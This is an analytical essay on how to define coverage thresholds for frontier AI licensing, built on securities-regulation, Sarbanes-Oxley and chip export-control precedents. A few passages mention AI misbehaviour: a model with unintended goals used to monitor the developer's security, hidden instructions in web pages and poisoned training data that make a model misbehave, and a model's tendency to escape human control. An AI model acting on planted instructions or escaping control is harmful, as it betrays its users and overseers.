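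Many objections came from the cryptocurrency industry, which feared that the new wording would cover decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi is software on a shared digital ledger that lets people trade without a conventional intermediary. The investment firm a16z and the Blockchain Association said that it was unclear which digital assets were securities, and that some developers therefore could not tell whether the rule applied to them. Delphi Digital, another crypto firm, argued that some systems have no owner or operator who could be expected to comply. FINRA and the campaign group Better Markets agreed with the SEC that the rule should apply whatever technology a system used.

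The argument about missing operators is persuasive only for systems that have no operator. The SEC noted that many supposedly decentralised systems also use ordinary websites and servers, which somebody must run. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because a firm that cannot tell whether it needs a licence may abandon a lawful business or operate illegally.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with thirteen others, according to PLI's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Proposed Rulemaking Activities*. The SEC's notice, *Amendments Regarding the Definition of "Exchange" and Alternative Trading Systems (ATSs)* (2025), does not say whether the critics were right, only that any future action would begin with a new proposal.

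The functional wording lasted better. The 1934 phrase about bringing together purchasers and sellers still fits electronic markets, while the SEC's 1990 interpretation lasted eight years. In Rule 3b-16, only the reference to orders became outdated, because it describes one way of trading. But functional wording also covers activities that nobody meant to license, so it needs exclusions and a regulator that can revise them.

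### Form and function in an AI licence

A training compute threshold is closer to the 1990 reading than to Rule 3b-16, because it describes one way of making a capable model and can miss models made in other ways. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI improved o1 largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, and by letting it reason for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in that year's California bill.

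The obvious functional alternative is to license models that can do specified dangerous things. This would avoid tying the law to one training method, but dangerous abilities are harder to identify than the matching of buyers with sellers, which an inspector can see at a trading venue. Researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of those properties may appear during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for it.

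Another kind of functional rule covers what people do with AI, and it can apply to a very wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would help decide who saw the advert.

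For now, a compute threshold may be the best trigger despite its faults, because developers can calculate it in advance. The history of the exchange definition suggests keeping the number out of the statutory definition. Congress could describe the activity in general terms, as it did in 1934, and let a regulator set and revise the technical test. The SEC replaced its 1990 reading of the exchange definition without Congress having to write a new one. The FRONTIER Act would not allow an equivalent correction, because it would let thresholds be raised but not lowered.

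### The powerful model that nobody releases

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual American threshold, and uses it only for its own research. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on which activity the law covers.

| What the licence covers | When the developer needs permission | Does it reach the in-house model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
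| The training run | Before training starts | Yes | The regulator must judge a model that does not exist yet |
| The model | Before anyone operates it | Yes | The law must say when an altered model becomes a new one |
| Release | Before outsiders get access | No | A thief or the developer's own staff could misuse the model first |
| Internal use | Before staff put it to work | Yes | The law must separate testing from use |
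| The developer | Once the company passes a test of size | Yes, if the company is large enough | Small developers escape |

The release licence is the only one that doesn't cover this model at all, and the EU AI Act has a similar gap. If only release required a licence, a developer could run the model for years without applying for one.

A model can pose risks before its developer releases it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a model to make money on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems and staff involved. They also imagine a developer using a model with unintended goals to build new models or monitor the developer's own security. A fault in the first model could then spread to everything it helped to make or protect.

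Securities regulators have dealt with in-house activity too. Brokers run internal systems to manage and match their own customers' orders. The SEC's 1998 proposal left such a system outside the definition of an exchange if only the broker's staff could see the orders and the broker did not tell customers how it matched them. The SEC still required brokers to keep records of these systems, including who had access and the volume of trading.

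Record-keeping alone would be a weak safeguard for AI. A broker's internal matching mainly affects its own customers, who can complain or leave, whereas an in-house model could harm people who have never dealt with the developer and don't know the model exists. Flaum's point about the Delta system, that having only expert users does not protect everyone else from a system's effects, applies more strongly here.

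An internal-use licence would need a workable starting point, because a developer has to run a model to test it. The regulator could allow tests on isolated computers but require permission before the model works on the company's live systems, helps to train a successor or controls money. A training licence could supplement this check but not replace it, because the regulator would approve a plan before anyone had seen what the finished model could do.

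### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, would apply frontier AI rules to large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties could range from publishing information to close supervision like that of nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue for a licence in particular.

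Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own two models that are dangerous only in combination. A rule about individual models could miss all of these. They think frontier AI is more like banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, than like drugs, which regulators approve one at a time.

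Covering the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under a model-based rule, someone must decide which changes are large enough to need a fresh report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and report major decisions in between.

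Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and they think such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small to be covered. They accept that their approach might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and say they have no "very good answer" for regulating those companies.

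That concession is serious, because a spending test measures how much a developer spent on research, not what its models can do. The sample wording also covers only research aimed at models with a wide range of abilities, so it would apparently not cover a company that spent $2 billion on a specialised model for designing viruses, however dangerous the model was.

A company may know that it needs a licence without knowing which of its decisions need approval. Instinet was a registered broker-dealer throughout the 1990s, so the SEC had authority over the company. But Instinet did not have a market's duties, such as treating users fairly, because broker-dealer rules were not designed to impose them. A company-wide AI licence could leave a similar gap if it did not name the acts that need permission. It would also be awkward to enforce if the only sanction were withdrawal, which would shut down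 harmless products along with the dangerous model.

The two approaches work better together. A developer's size could determine whether it needs a licence, and the licence could require separate approval for large training runs, significant internal use and release. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed triggers, including one that combines training compute with spending. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers already do something similar, but they also require revenue. A spending test without that condition would cover a research company in any year when it spent more than $1 billion, even if it had sold nothing.

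It would still miss a developer that built an equally capable model for $200 million. To reach that developer, the law would also need a trigger based on the model itself.

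## Choosing what the threshold measures and where it sits

The history of Regulation ATS suggests that what a coverage threshold measures matters at least as much as its level, which arguments about AI often focus on (10^25 or 10^26 operations, for example). The SEC tied the heavier duties to each system's share of trading, but dark pools escaped some of those duties for reasons unrelated to their size.

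### The ladder of duties in Regulation ATS

By December 1998, when the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, alternative trading systems handled more than 20% of orders in Nasdaq shares. Dealers were using Instinet to quote one another better prices than they offered the public, and some systems had been unable to handle surges in trading. The SEC also wanted to keep it cheap to start a new system, so it made a system's duties grow with its share of trading.

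| Duty | 1998 rule | After the 2005 change | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reports and keep records | From the start | From the start | From the start |
| Publish the best displayed orders and let outside brokers trade with them | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Set written standards for admitting customers and apply them fairly | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Test computer capacity and plan for breakdowns | 20% | 20% | 20%, for bonds only |

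For listed shares, the test applies to each company's shares separately, and a system meets it only if it reaches the threshold in at least four of the previous six calendar months. Suppose a system handles 6% of trading in a company's shares, or an average of 600,000 of the 10 million traded across the market each day. If it does so in January, February, April and May but falls to 3% in March and June, it has passed the 5% threshold in four of the six months, and from July it must publish its best displayed orders for that company's shares. It doesn't have to do so for another company if it handles only 2% of trading in that company's shares.

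This method prevents one busy month from triggering a duty, but it also lets a fast-growing trading system stay above the threshold for three months with no new duties. That delay does little harm in share trading, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule for AI models that could be dangerous on the day of release.

The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) lowered the threshold for fair access from 20% to 5%. The SEC then delayed the 29 August compliance date by thirty days because firms had asked how the rule applied to different business models. The capacity threshold stayed at 20% for shares, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for alternative trading systems* (2007) shows. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* later proposed moving that threshold into separate rules, and the capacity threshold in Regulation ATS now covers only municipal and corporate bonds.

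### Why the ladder did not reach dark pools

A trading system must publish its orders only if it has at least 5% of trading in a share and displays customers' orders to someone other than its own staff. A dark pool that shows its orders to nobody would therefore be exempt even with half the trading in a share. The SEC included the display condition because it wanted to stop systems from showing good prices only to a favoured few, which a fully dark pool does not do.

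The fair-access and capacity duties had a similar exception. They did not apply to a system that matched customers' orders with one another, kept the orders hidden and took its prices from the public feed. Many dark pools work roughly this way. Under the 2007 text, such a pool could exceed both the 5% and 20% thresholds without taking on any of the three volume-based duties.

By 2009 some dark pools were sending selected traders "indications of interest", private messages with enough detail about a hidden order for the recipient to trade against it. The SEC's *Regulation of Non-Public Trading Interest* (2009) proposed to treat these messages as quotations, except for certain very large trades, and to lower the threshold for publishing orders from 5% to 0.25%.

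The SEC counted about 29 active dark pools, up from about 10 in 2002. Together they handled 7.2% of share volume in the second quarter of 2009, but no single pool had more than 1.3%. A 5% threshold suits a market with a few large venues but can miss many small ones that matter collectively. The SEC chose 0.25% because it expected that level to cover most established systems that sent the messages, while leaving new ones room to start.

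The size of the proposed cut surprised observers, according to WilmerHale's *Dark Pools Under SEC Spotlight*. An analyst quoted in the industry publication The Trade expected brokers to resist and the SEC to settle on a higher figure. The SEC never adopted the cut, and the threshold in the eCFR is still 5%.

Even at 0.25%, a pool could have avoided the duty by no longer sending the messages to more than one person. The SEC acknowledged this and noted that some systems already shared no information about their orders. The proposal would have ended selective disclosure, but it might have led pools to share less about their orders instead of making them public.

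### Five possible measures for AI

An AI threshold could use any of the measures below, alone or in combination.

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses | Who can check it | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of training, a rough guide to capability | Gains from better methods or from longer reasoning when the model is in use | The developer, or a supplier with records of chip use | Roughly before training; fully afterwards |
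| Development spending | The size of a company's research effort | Capable models that cost little to make | Auditors and tax authorities | As a budget beforehand; as a total afterwards |
| Revenue | Commercial success and ability to pay for compliance | Free models, in-house models and laboratories living on investors' money | Auditors and tax authorities | After sales begin |
| Users | How many people and businesses rely on a model | In-house models and downloaded copies | Anyone with access to the developer's service records | After release |
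| Tested capability | What a model can do under test conditions | Abilities that testers did not look for or could not bring out | Testers with access to the model | Late in training or afterwards |

Compute and spending are the only usable figures a regulator can get before a model exists, so the threshold for a training licence has to be based on one or both. The threshold for a licence to release a model or use it internally can also be based on test results.

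### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

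Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, the developer could train the same model on about 167 trillion tokens, or train one with about 556 billion active parameters on the same data. If the model had a trillion parameters in total but used only 100 billion at a time, the answer would still be 1.8 × 10^25. Someone who used the total instead would get 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the American threshold applied.

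A regulator can check the figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer rented 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them working at 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 52 days. If the cloud company's records showed the same chips running for a year, the developer would need to explain the difference. The records alone would not prove the figure wrong, because the developer might also have used the chips for other experiments or to serve customers.

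The formula is only an estimate, and it covers a single run. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that a law would have to either count or exclude. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, which repeats some of the work. A developer may try a new technique that adds nothing to the model's abilities. A future model might keep learning from its users, so its training would never end. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, and so disagree about whether it covers a particular model.

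### How training compute loses touch with capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, mostly defended that figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Several developments have since made it less accurate for that purpose.

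Post-training, the work a developer does on a model after it has learned from its main body of data, has grown as a share of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it once took about 1%. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to rise. Counting post-training can decide whether the law covers a model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run would stay below the American threshold if post-training made up 1% of the total, but would exceed it, at about 1.1 × 10^26, if post-training made up 20%.

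The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it cannot correct for differences in how much each operation achieves. Many people in the industry expected reinforcement learning to drive future gains with far less compute than earlier methods needed. If they are right, two models with the same total compute could have very different abilities.

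Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into a training threshold. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. The example model would use about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about 100 times as many if it first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning often improves the answer but leaves the training total at 1.8 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 lecture in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the effect of reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. His comparison is not a general measurement, but even a much smaller gain would let a model below the threshold compete with some above it.

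Small models can also catch up with large ones. The successor to o1-mini, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. By the formula, a model of that size would need the 167 trillion tokens calculated above to reach the American threshold.

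A developer can make a strong small model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below either threshold. Generating all those tokens with a model that has 500 billion active parameters takes another 10^25 operations. Counting that work would put the small model just above the EU threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute used to generate training data, so it is unclear whether that compute counts under the bill.

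Better algorithms have the same effect on every developer at once. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by 90%, a model that once took 5 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 and drop below the American threshold. AI may also help to find such methods. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, OpenAI reported "early signs" of AI speeding up AI development (Khan's 2026 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines the proposal clause by clause). Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should cover a small model because a larger, covered model designed it. A compute rule that handled such cases sensibly would be very hard to write.

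Defenders of compute thresholds have good replies to some of these objections. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, and nobody had found a better technical property of models to use instead. They also concede that the most powerful new models will probably exceed any threshold set today. A threshold would therefore fail mainly among smaller models and would still cover the largest developers.

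That makes compute more useful for identifying companies than for judging models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and regulate its risky activities as a whole. OpenAI's small models would fall under such a law if one of its large models had crossed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act also uses compute to identify developers, but it requires a safety plan only for their frontier models, so a dangerous small model from the same company could fall outside the plan. Neither approach would cover a separate company that distilled a capable model without training a large one.

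### Spending, revenue and the $3 billion laboratory

Development spending changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators can understand it without knowing how a model works, so Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates. But such a threshold will overstate the importance of a wasteful company and understate that of an efficient one. A laboratory with donated computing time might report little spending.

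The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold counts money spent on security and safety evaluation as well as training. A developer just below $1 billion could therefore cross it by hiring more safety testers. Excluding those costs would remove this small disincentive to safety work, although companies might then label ordinary research as safety work. Counting only spending on compute would be simpler, but it would miss salaries and data.

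Revenue is easy to audit and gives some idea of whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. A laboratory that spends $3 billion in three years training frontier models and sells nothing would fall below any revenue threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, such a laboratory stays in the lowest tier until its revenue over 36 months passes $50 million. Money from investors would not ordinarily count as revenue, so the laboratory could raise and spend another $3 billion without leaving that tier.

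Releasing a model free of charge would not change this. The laboratory would have to publish a report with the release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments done under its safety plan. But the bill does not require a company in the lowest tier to have such a plan, so a laboratory without one could apparently leave that part of the report empty.

Now suppose the bill has been law for several years, and the laboratory starts selling access on 1 March. By the middle of June it has taken in $60 million. The bill tests a company's size on the first day of each month, so the laboratory becomes a large developer on 1 July. It then has 90 days, until 29 September, to publish a safety plan, register and arrange its first audit. By that deadline, customers would have been using the model for almost seven months, and the laboratory's staff might have been using it for years.

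The spending test already protects small companies, which is the usual reason given for a revenue test. A company must meet both tests to count as a large developer, so the revenue test changes the result only for companies that have spent at least $1 billion, and few of those need protection as small businesses. Much like the display condition in Regulation ATS, the revenue test excludes some organisations that the size test would otherwise cover.

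Congress could remove the revenue condition or require a developer to meet only one of the two conditions. The second option would also cover a company that had spent less than $1 billion but earned more than $50 million. It would not cover ordinary software firms, because a company must have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to be in any tier.

### Users and tested capability

The number of users is the closest AI equivalent to a trading system's market share, because it shows how far the damage from a failure could spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that the model reads, or plant text in its training data that makes it misbehave later. Either attack could disrupt many organisations at once, even if the model had no unusual ability to cause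 harm.

A user threshold would therefore suit duties about reliability, security and backup plans, as the 20% threshold did for trading systems. It would be a bad trigger for a licence meant to stop models being misused for biological weapons, because one malicious user can be enough to cause harm and an in-house model has no outside users. Users are also hard to count. A single business customer may put a model inside a product with millions of users, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see who runs the copies.

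Tested capability is the measure closest to the danger. It would catch a small model with dangerous capabilities, however the developer made it, and leave out a large harmless one. But agreeing on the test is difficult. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the proposal does not define the threshold for testing. It also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of the duties depend on that term.

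According to Khan, there was no accepted way to measure either a model's tendency to escape human control or AI's progress in improving itself. Evaluators had not agreed on common methods even for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A law can require CAISI to develop such methods, but Khan warns that this could take years. She compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

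Khan is also concerned about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it evaluates and to rely partly on their measurements. Those companies know the most about the models, so excluding them would probably produce worse tests. But whoever sets the pass mark largely decides who needs a licence, whatever the statute provides. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

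A law could require every developer above a fairly low compute threshold to submit its model for testing, and use the results to determine whether the developer needs a licence to release or use the model. Mandatory testing would give developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. The law would still need another way to find capable models below the threshold, such as a power to order tests when there is evidence of a particular danger.

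### Fixed and relative levels

Regulation ATS uses relative thresholds, such as 5% of trading, which is a different number of shares each month. Most AI thresholds are fixed. A fixed threshold lets a developer know before training begins whether it will be covered, but it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that this would burden smaller firms and divert a regulator with few experts from the most advanced models.

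California's legislators tried to deal with this in SB 1047 by covering a model only if its compute also cost at least $100 million. This condition raises the compute threshold as prices fall. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and $50 million the next, a developer could then perform almost 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The condition spares small companies from regulation, but it does so by exempting models as capable as those the law previously covered.

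A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the leading models. Suppose developers needed a licence for any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 would need no licence, although that is three times the usual American figure. If that model could help someone make a biological weapon, the existence of a competitor's larger model would not reduce the danger.

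Whether a relative or a fixed threshold is better depends on the purpose of the duty. A relative threshold suits close study of the newest models, whose risks nobody yet understands, and keeps the number of developers under study manageable. A fixed threshold is better for known dangers, because these do not shrink as the frontier advances. A licence could require both basic safeguards above a fixed level and more intensive review for models near the frontier.

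Relative thresholds also need a reliable total or a known leader for comparison. A trading system can calculate its share because the consolidated tape reports the whole market's volume. AI developers often keep their training compute secret, so a company could not work out for itself whether it had reached a tenth of the largest run. The regulator would have to collect the figures and announce a threshold, perhaps once a year so that it did not change halfway through a training run. Anyone could multiply an exact threshold by ten to find the leader's compute, so the regulator might round the threshold before publishing it.

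To collect those figures, the regulator would need reports from developers well below the licensing threshold. Regulation ATS has required quarterly reports from even the smallest systems since it took effect. An AI law could similarly require a short notice of any training run above 10^25 operations, including runs for models the developer plans to keep in-house.

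## Stopping firms from splitting or shrinking to stay below the threshold

A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by a tenth and finish just below the usual American threshold. The model would probably be almost as capable, and the developer would avoid any duties that begin there. Economists call it bunching when more firms sit just below a legal threshold than their normal spread of sizes would predict. There are too few frontier AI developers to study this statistically, so the best evidence comes from small US public companies.

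### Companies that stayed below $75 million

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's controls over its financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check them. In 2003 the SEC gave companies more time to comply if their public float was below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers and other large holders. The SEC extended the deadline several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

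Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that the delay gave some companies a reason to stay small. In an April 2008 draft of the paper, they compared exempt companies with companies that Section 404 already covered, all worth $150 million or less. Shrinking a little would not have helped the covered companies, because until December 2005 a company could leave that group only by keeping both its revenue and its float below $25 million for two years.

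A further test checked whether the gap between the groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed. In a sample of 6,946 yearly observations, the exemption raised a company's chance of being below $75 million one year later by about 8.5 percentage points. The average chance across the sample was 77%.

The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. The SEC measured float on a single day, at the end of a company's second financial quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to push down the share price. The two groups differed in size, with a median float of $25 million for exempt companies and $91 million for covered ones, so other economic changes might have affected them differently. But the exempt companies did less of all this when they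 were further from the threshold, as one would expect if they were trying to stay below it.

### What companies will pay to avoid a rule

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines the $75 million threshold and two others. Companies with a float below $25 million could once file simpler reports, and since 2012 newly listed companies have lost several concessions if their float passes $700 million. Companies bunched below all three thresholds in the years when the rules applied, but not in other years or below arbitrary figures that had no regulatory effect.

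Ewens and colleagues used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A company can reduce its float by borrowing money and returning it to shareholders, but too much debt is expensive. A company just above the threshold needs to borrow only a little, while one far above it would spend less by complying. The two costs are equal for some company in between, and the cost of its extra debt shows how much it would pay to avoid the rules. At the $75 million threshold, the 2022 draft estimated that this company would have had a float of about $95 million without the extra borrowing.

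*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) later estimated the cost of the three sets of rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. It estimated a total of 4.3% for the median US public company. That figure is less certain because it extends the results to companies far from any threshold, and other assumptions gave estimates from 2.1% to 6.3%. None of these estimates includes the benefits to investors or the public, so they cannot show whether the rules were worthwhile.

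Gao and colleagues found that companies cut investment to stay below the threshold, while Ewens and colleagues found more debt and no significant change in investment. The difference matters for policy because a company that invests less has at least reduced the activity the rule is about, while one that only rearranges its finances has escaped the rule without changing its business.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, looked at companies with floats between $66 million and $75 million from 2003 to 2015 and found 151 more observations than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of the bunching came before 2010. Dharmapala estimated that bunching companies had reduced their floats by up to $1.2 million, far less than the $20 million implied by the 2022 draft. The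 gap may be partly due to the dates, since Ewens and colleagues studied this threshold only up to 2007. Their method also allows for companies that land well below the threshold because they cannot control their share price. The evidence that companies bunch is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how much they will shrink to do so. Dharmapala also warns that a lack of bunching can mean either that complying with a rule costs little or that avoiding it costs a lot.

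An AI developer can control its training compute far more precisely than a company can control its share price, because it can stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If the duties above 10^26 were burdensome, bunching among AI developers could be sharper than any in the share data. The leading companies would be unlikely to stay below the threshold, because they would fall behind their competitors. Ewens made a similar point to Columbia Business School about public companies, which want to grow and so tend to cross a threshold eventually. The developers most likely to bunch are those just behind the leaders, whose models may still be capable enough to worry a regulator.

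### Twenty venues at 4.9%

A firm has to give up some of its size to shrink below a threshold, but it may lose very little by splitting. If the law required a licence for any trading venue that handles at least 5% of the trading in a share, twenty venues with 4.9% each could handle 98% of the trading without a licence.

The right defence depends on who owns the twenty venues. If five companies own four each, the regulator can add up each company's venues, which puts every company at 19.6% and brings them all under the rule. If twenty unrelated companies own one each, adding up by owner changes nothing, so the regulator would need a cap on the combined total. But a cap of 20% leaves room for only four venues of this size, so the regulator would have to choose the four or make all twenty shrink to 1%.

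The securities industry raised this problem in October 2026, a month after the SEC exempted some venues for tokenised stocks (digital tokens that represent listed shares) from registering as exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) explains that the order limits how many stocks a venue may offer and how much trading it may handle in each. In *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and asset managers, asked how the trading limits apply "across venues and in aggregate across the market". The order had taken effect without a comment period, and several venues had already announced that they might open within 30 days. An operator needs the answer before building a second venue, as does anyone trying to predict how large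 the exempt market could become.

A cap on the total makes less sense for AI models, because twenty models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each are not equivalent to one model trained with 1.8 × 10^27. Splitting is dangerous mainly when developers divide a single project among several companies or stages of training so that each piece falls below the threshold.

### Chips built to fit the export limits

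The nearest AI example is the licence that the US Commerce Department began to require in October 2022 for selling certain AI chips to China. A chip needed one if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 chip could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and its data rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

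By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a data rate of 400. It later cut the data rate of its faster H100 chip from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Both chips could be sold legally without a licence and were still very useful for training AI models.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate from the measure, so a data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small, efficient ones that each scored below the limit.

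Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new rule's lower tier began. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which helps a chip run a finished model for its users, but the rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of its memory and data rates. Under a January 2026 rule, somewhat more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, still need a licence, but the department now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The conditions for that review include a limit on memory speed.

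The 2022 rule was easy to design around because a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered. Nvidia could keep the feature its customers valued more and give up some of the other. The FRONTIER Act's paired revenue and spending tests have the same weakness.

Chip rules are also easier to correct than a training threshold would be. The A800's specifications were public, so officials could see what Nvidia had done, but they still took almost a year to respond. A developer that stopped a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would not have to publish that figure unless a law required it.

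### Related companies and joint projects

Current measures differ in what they add together.

| Measure | Later training | Related companies | Period for money tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material changes to the original run | Counts affiliates' revenue | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | Adds "substantial" modifications to the original run | Counts affiliates' revenue and spending | Previous 36 months |
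| EU AI Act guidelines | Someone who modifies another company's model takes on duties above a third of its original compute | No company-size test for the systemic-risk tier | None |

An affiliate is usually a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Suppose a parent company divides $1.2 billion of AI spending equally among three subsidiaries. Each has spent only $400 million, but under the FRONTIER Act each would also count its affiliates' spending, and the $1.2 billion total exceeds the Act's $1 billion spending threshold.

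Companies will argue about who counts as an affiliate. Dharmapala describes research by Gao (2016) which found that companies facing higher Section 404 costs classed more of their shares as belonging to affiliates, which lowered their public float because it excludes those shares. By contrast, an AI developer would want as few affiliates as possible, because affiliates add to its total.

Joint projects are harder to cover with a rule about affiliates. If one laboratory spends $700 million on a model and an independent partner spends $600 million on the same model, both stay below the $1 billion threshold because neither controls the other. The law could count the full cost of a joint project towards each participant's total. It would need an exception for ordinary suppliers, or a cloud company could be classed as a frontier developer for renting out its computers. Lawmakers would also have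 to decide whether overseas affiliates count, as regulators did for swap dealers.

### Counting training that happens later or elsewhere

A developer could also split training into stages over time. Suppose it trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then improves it with two rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 2 × 10^25 operations. No single stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that California adds these stages together and advises companies to list every model they have trained or modified. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but only for "substantial" modifications. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set criteria for which modifications count as substantial.

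Adding up training operations is harder when different companies carry out the stages. Suppose company A publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company B adds 2 × 10^25, which takes the finished model above the American threshold. Requiring B to count A's operations would make B a frontier developer after doing 18% of the training, but letting B ignore them would mean two companies could both avoid the law by agreeing to divide a run.

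Counting all earlier work without any minimum would go too far. A university group that used a trivial amount of compute to adapt a large open-weight model to read medical notes could face the same duties as the company that built the model. Terms such as "material" and "substantial" should exclude such cases, but a developer cannot calculate in advance whether a change is substantial.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that means more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so B's 2 × 10^25 would not be enough. If B could neither find out nor estimate A's training compute, it would instead compare its own figure with a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model,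 that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so B would be covered. This fallback gives B a reason to find out how A trained the model, but B's duties can then depend on what A chooses to disclose.

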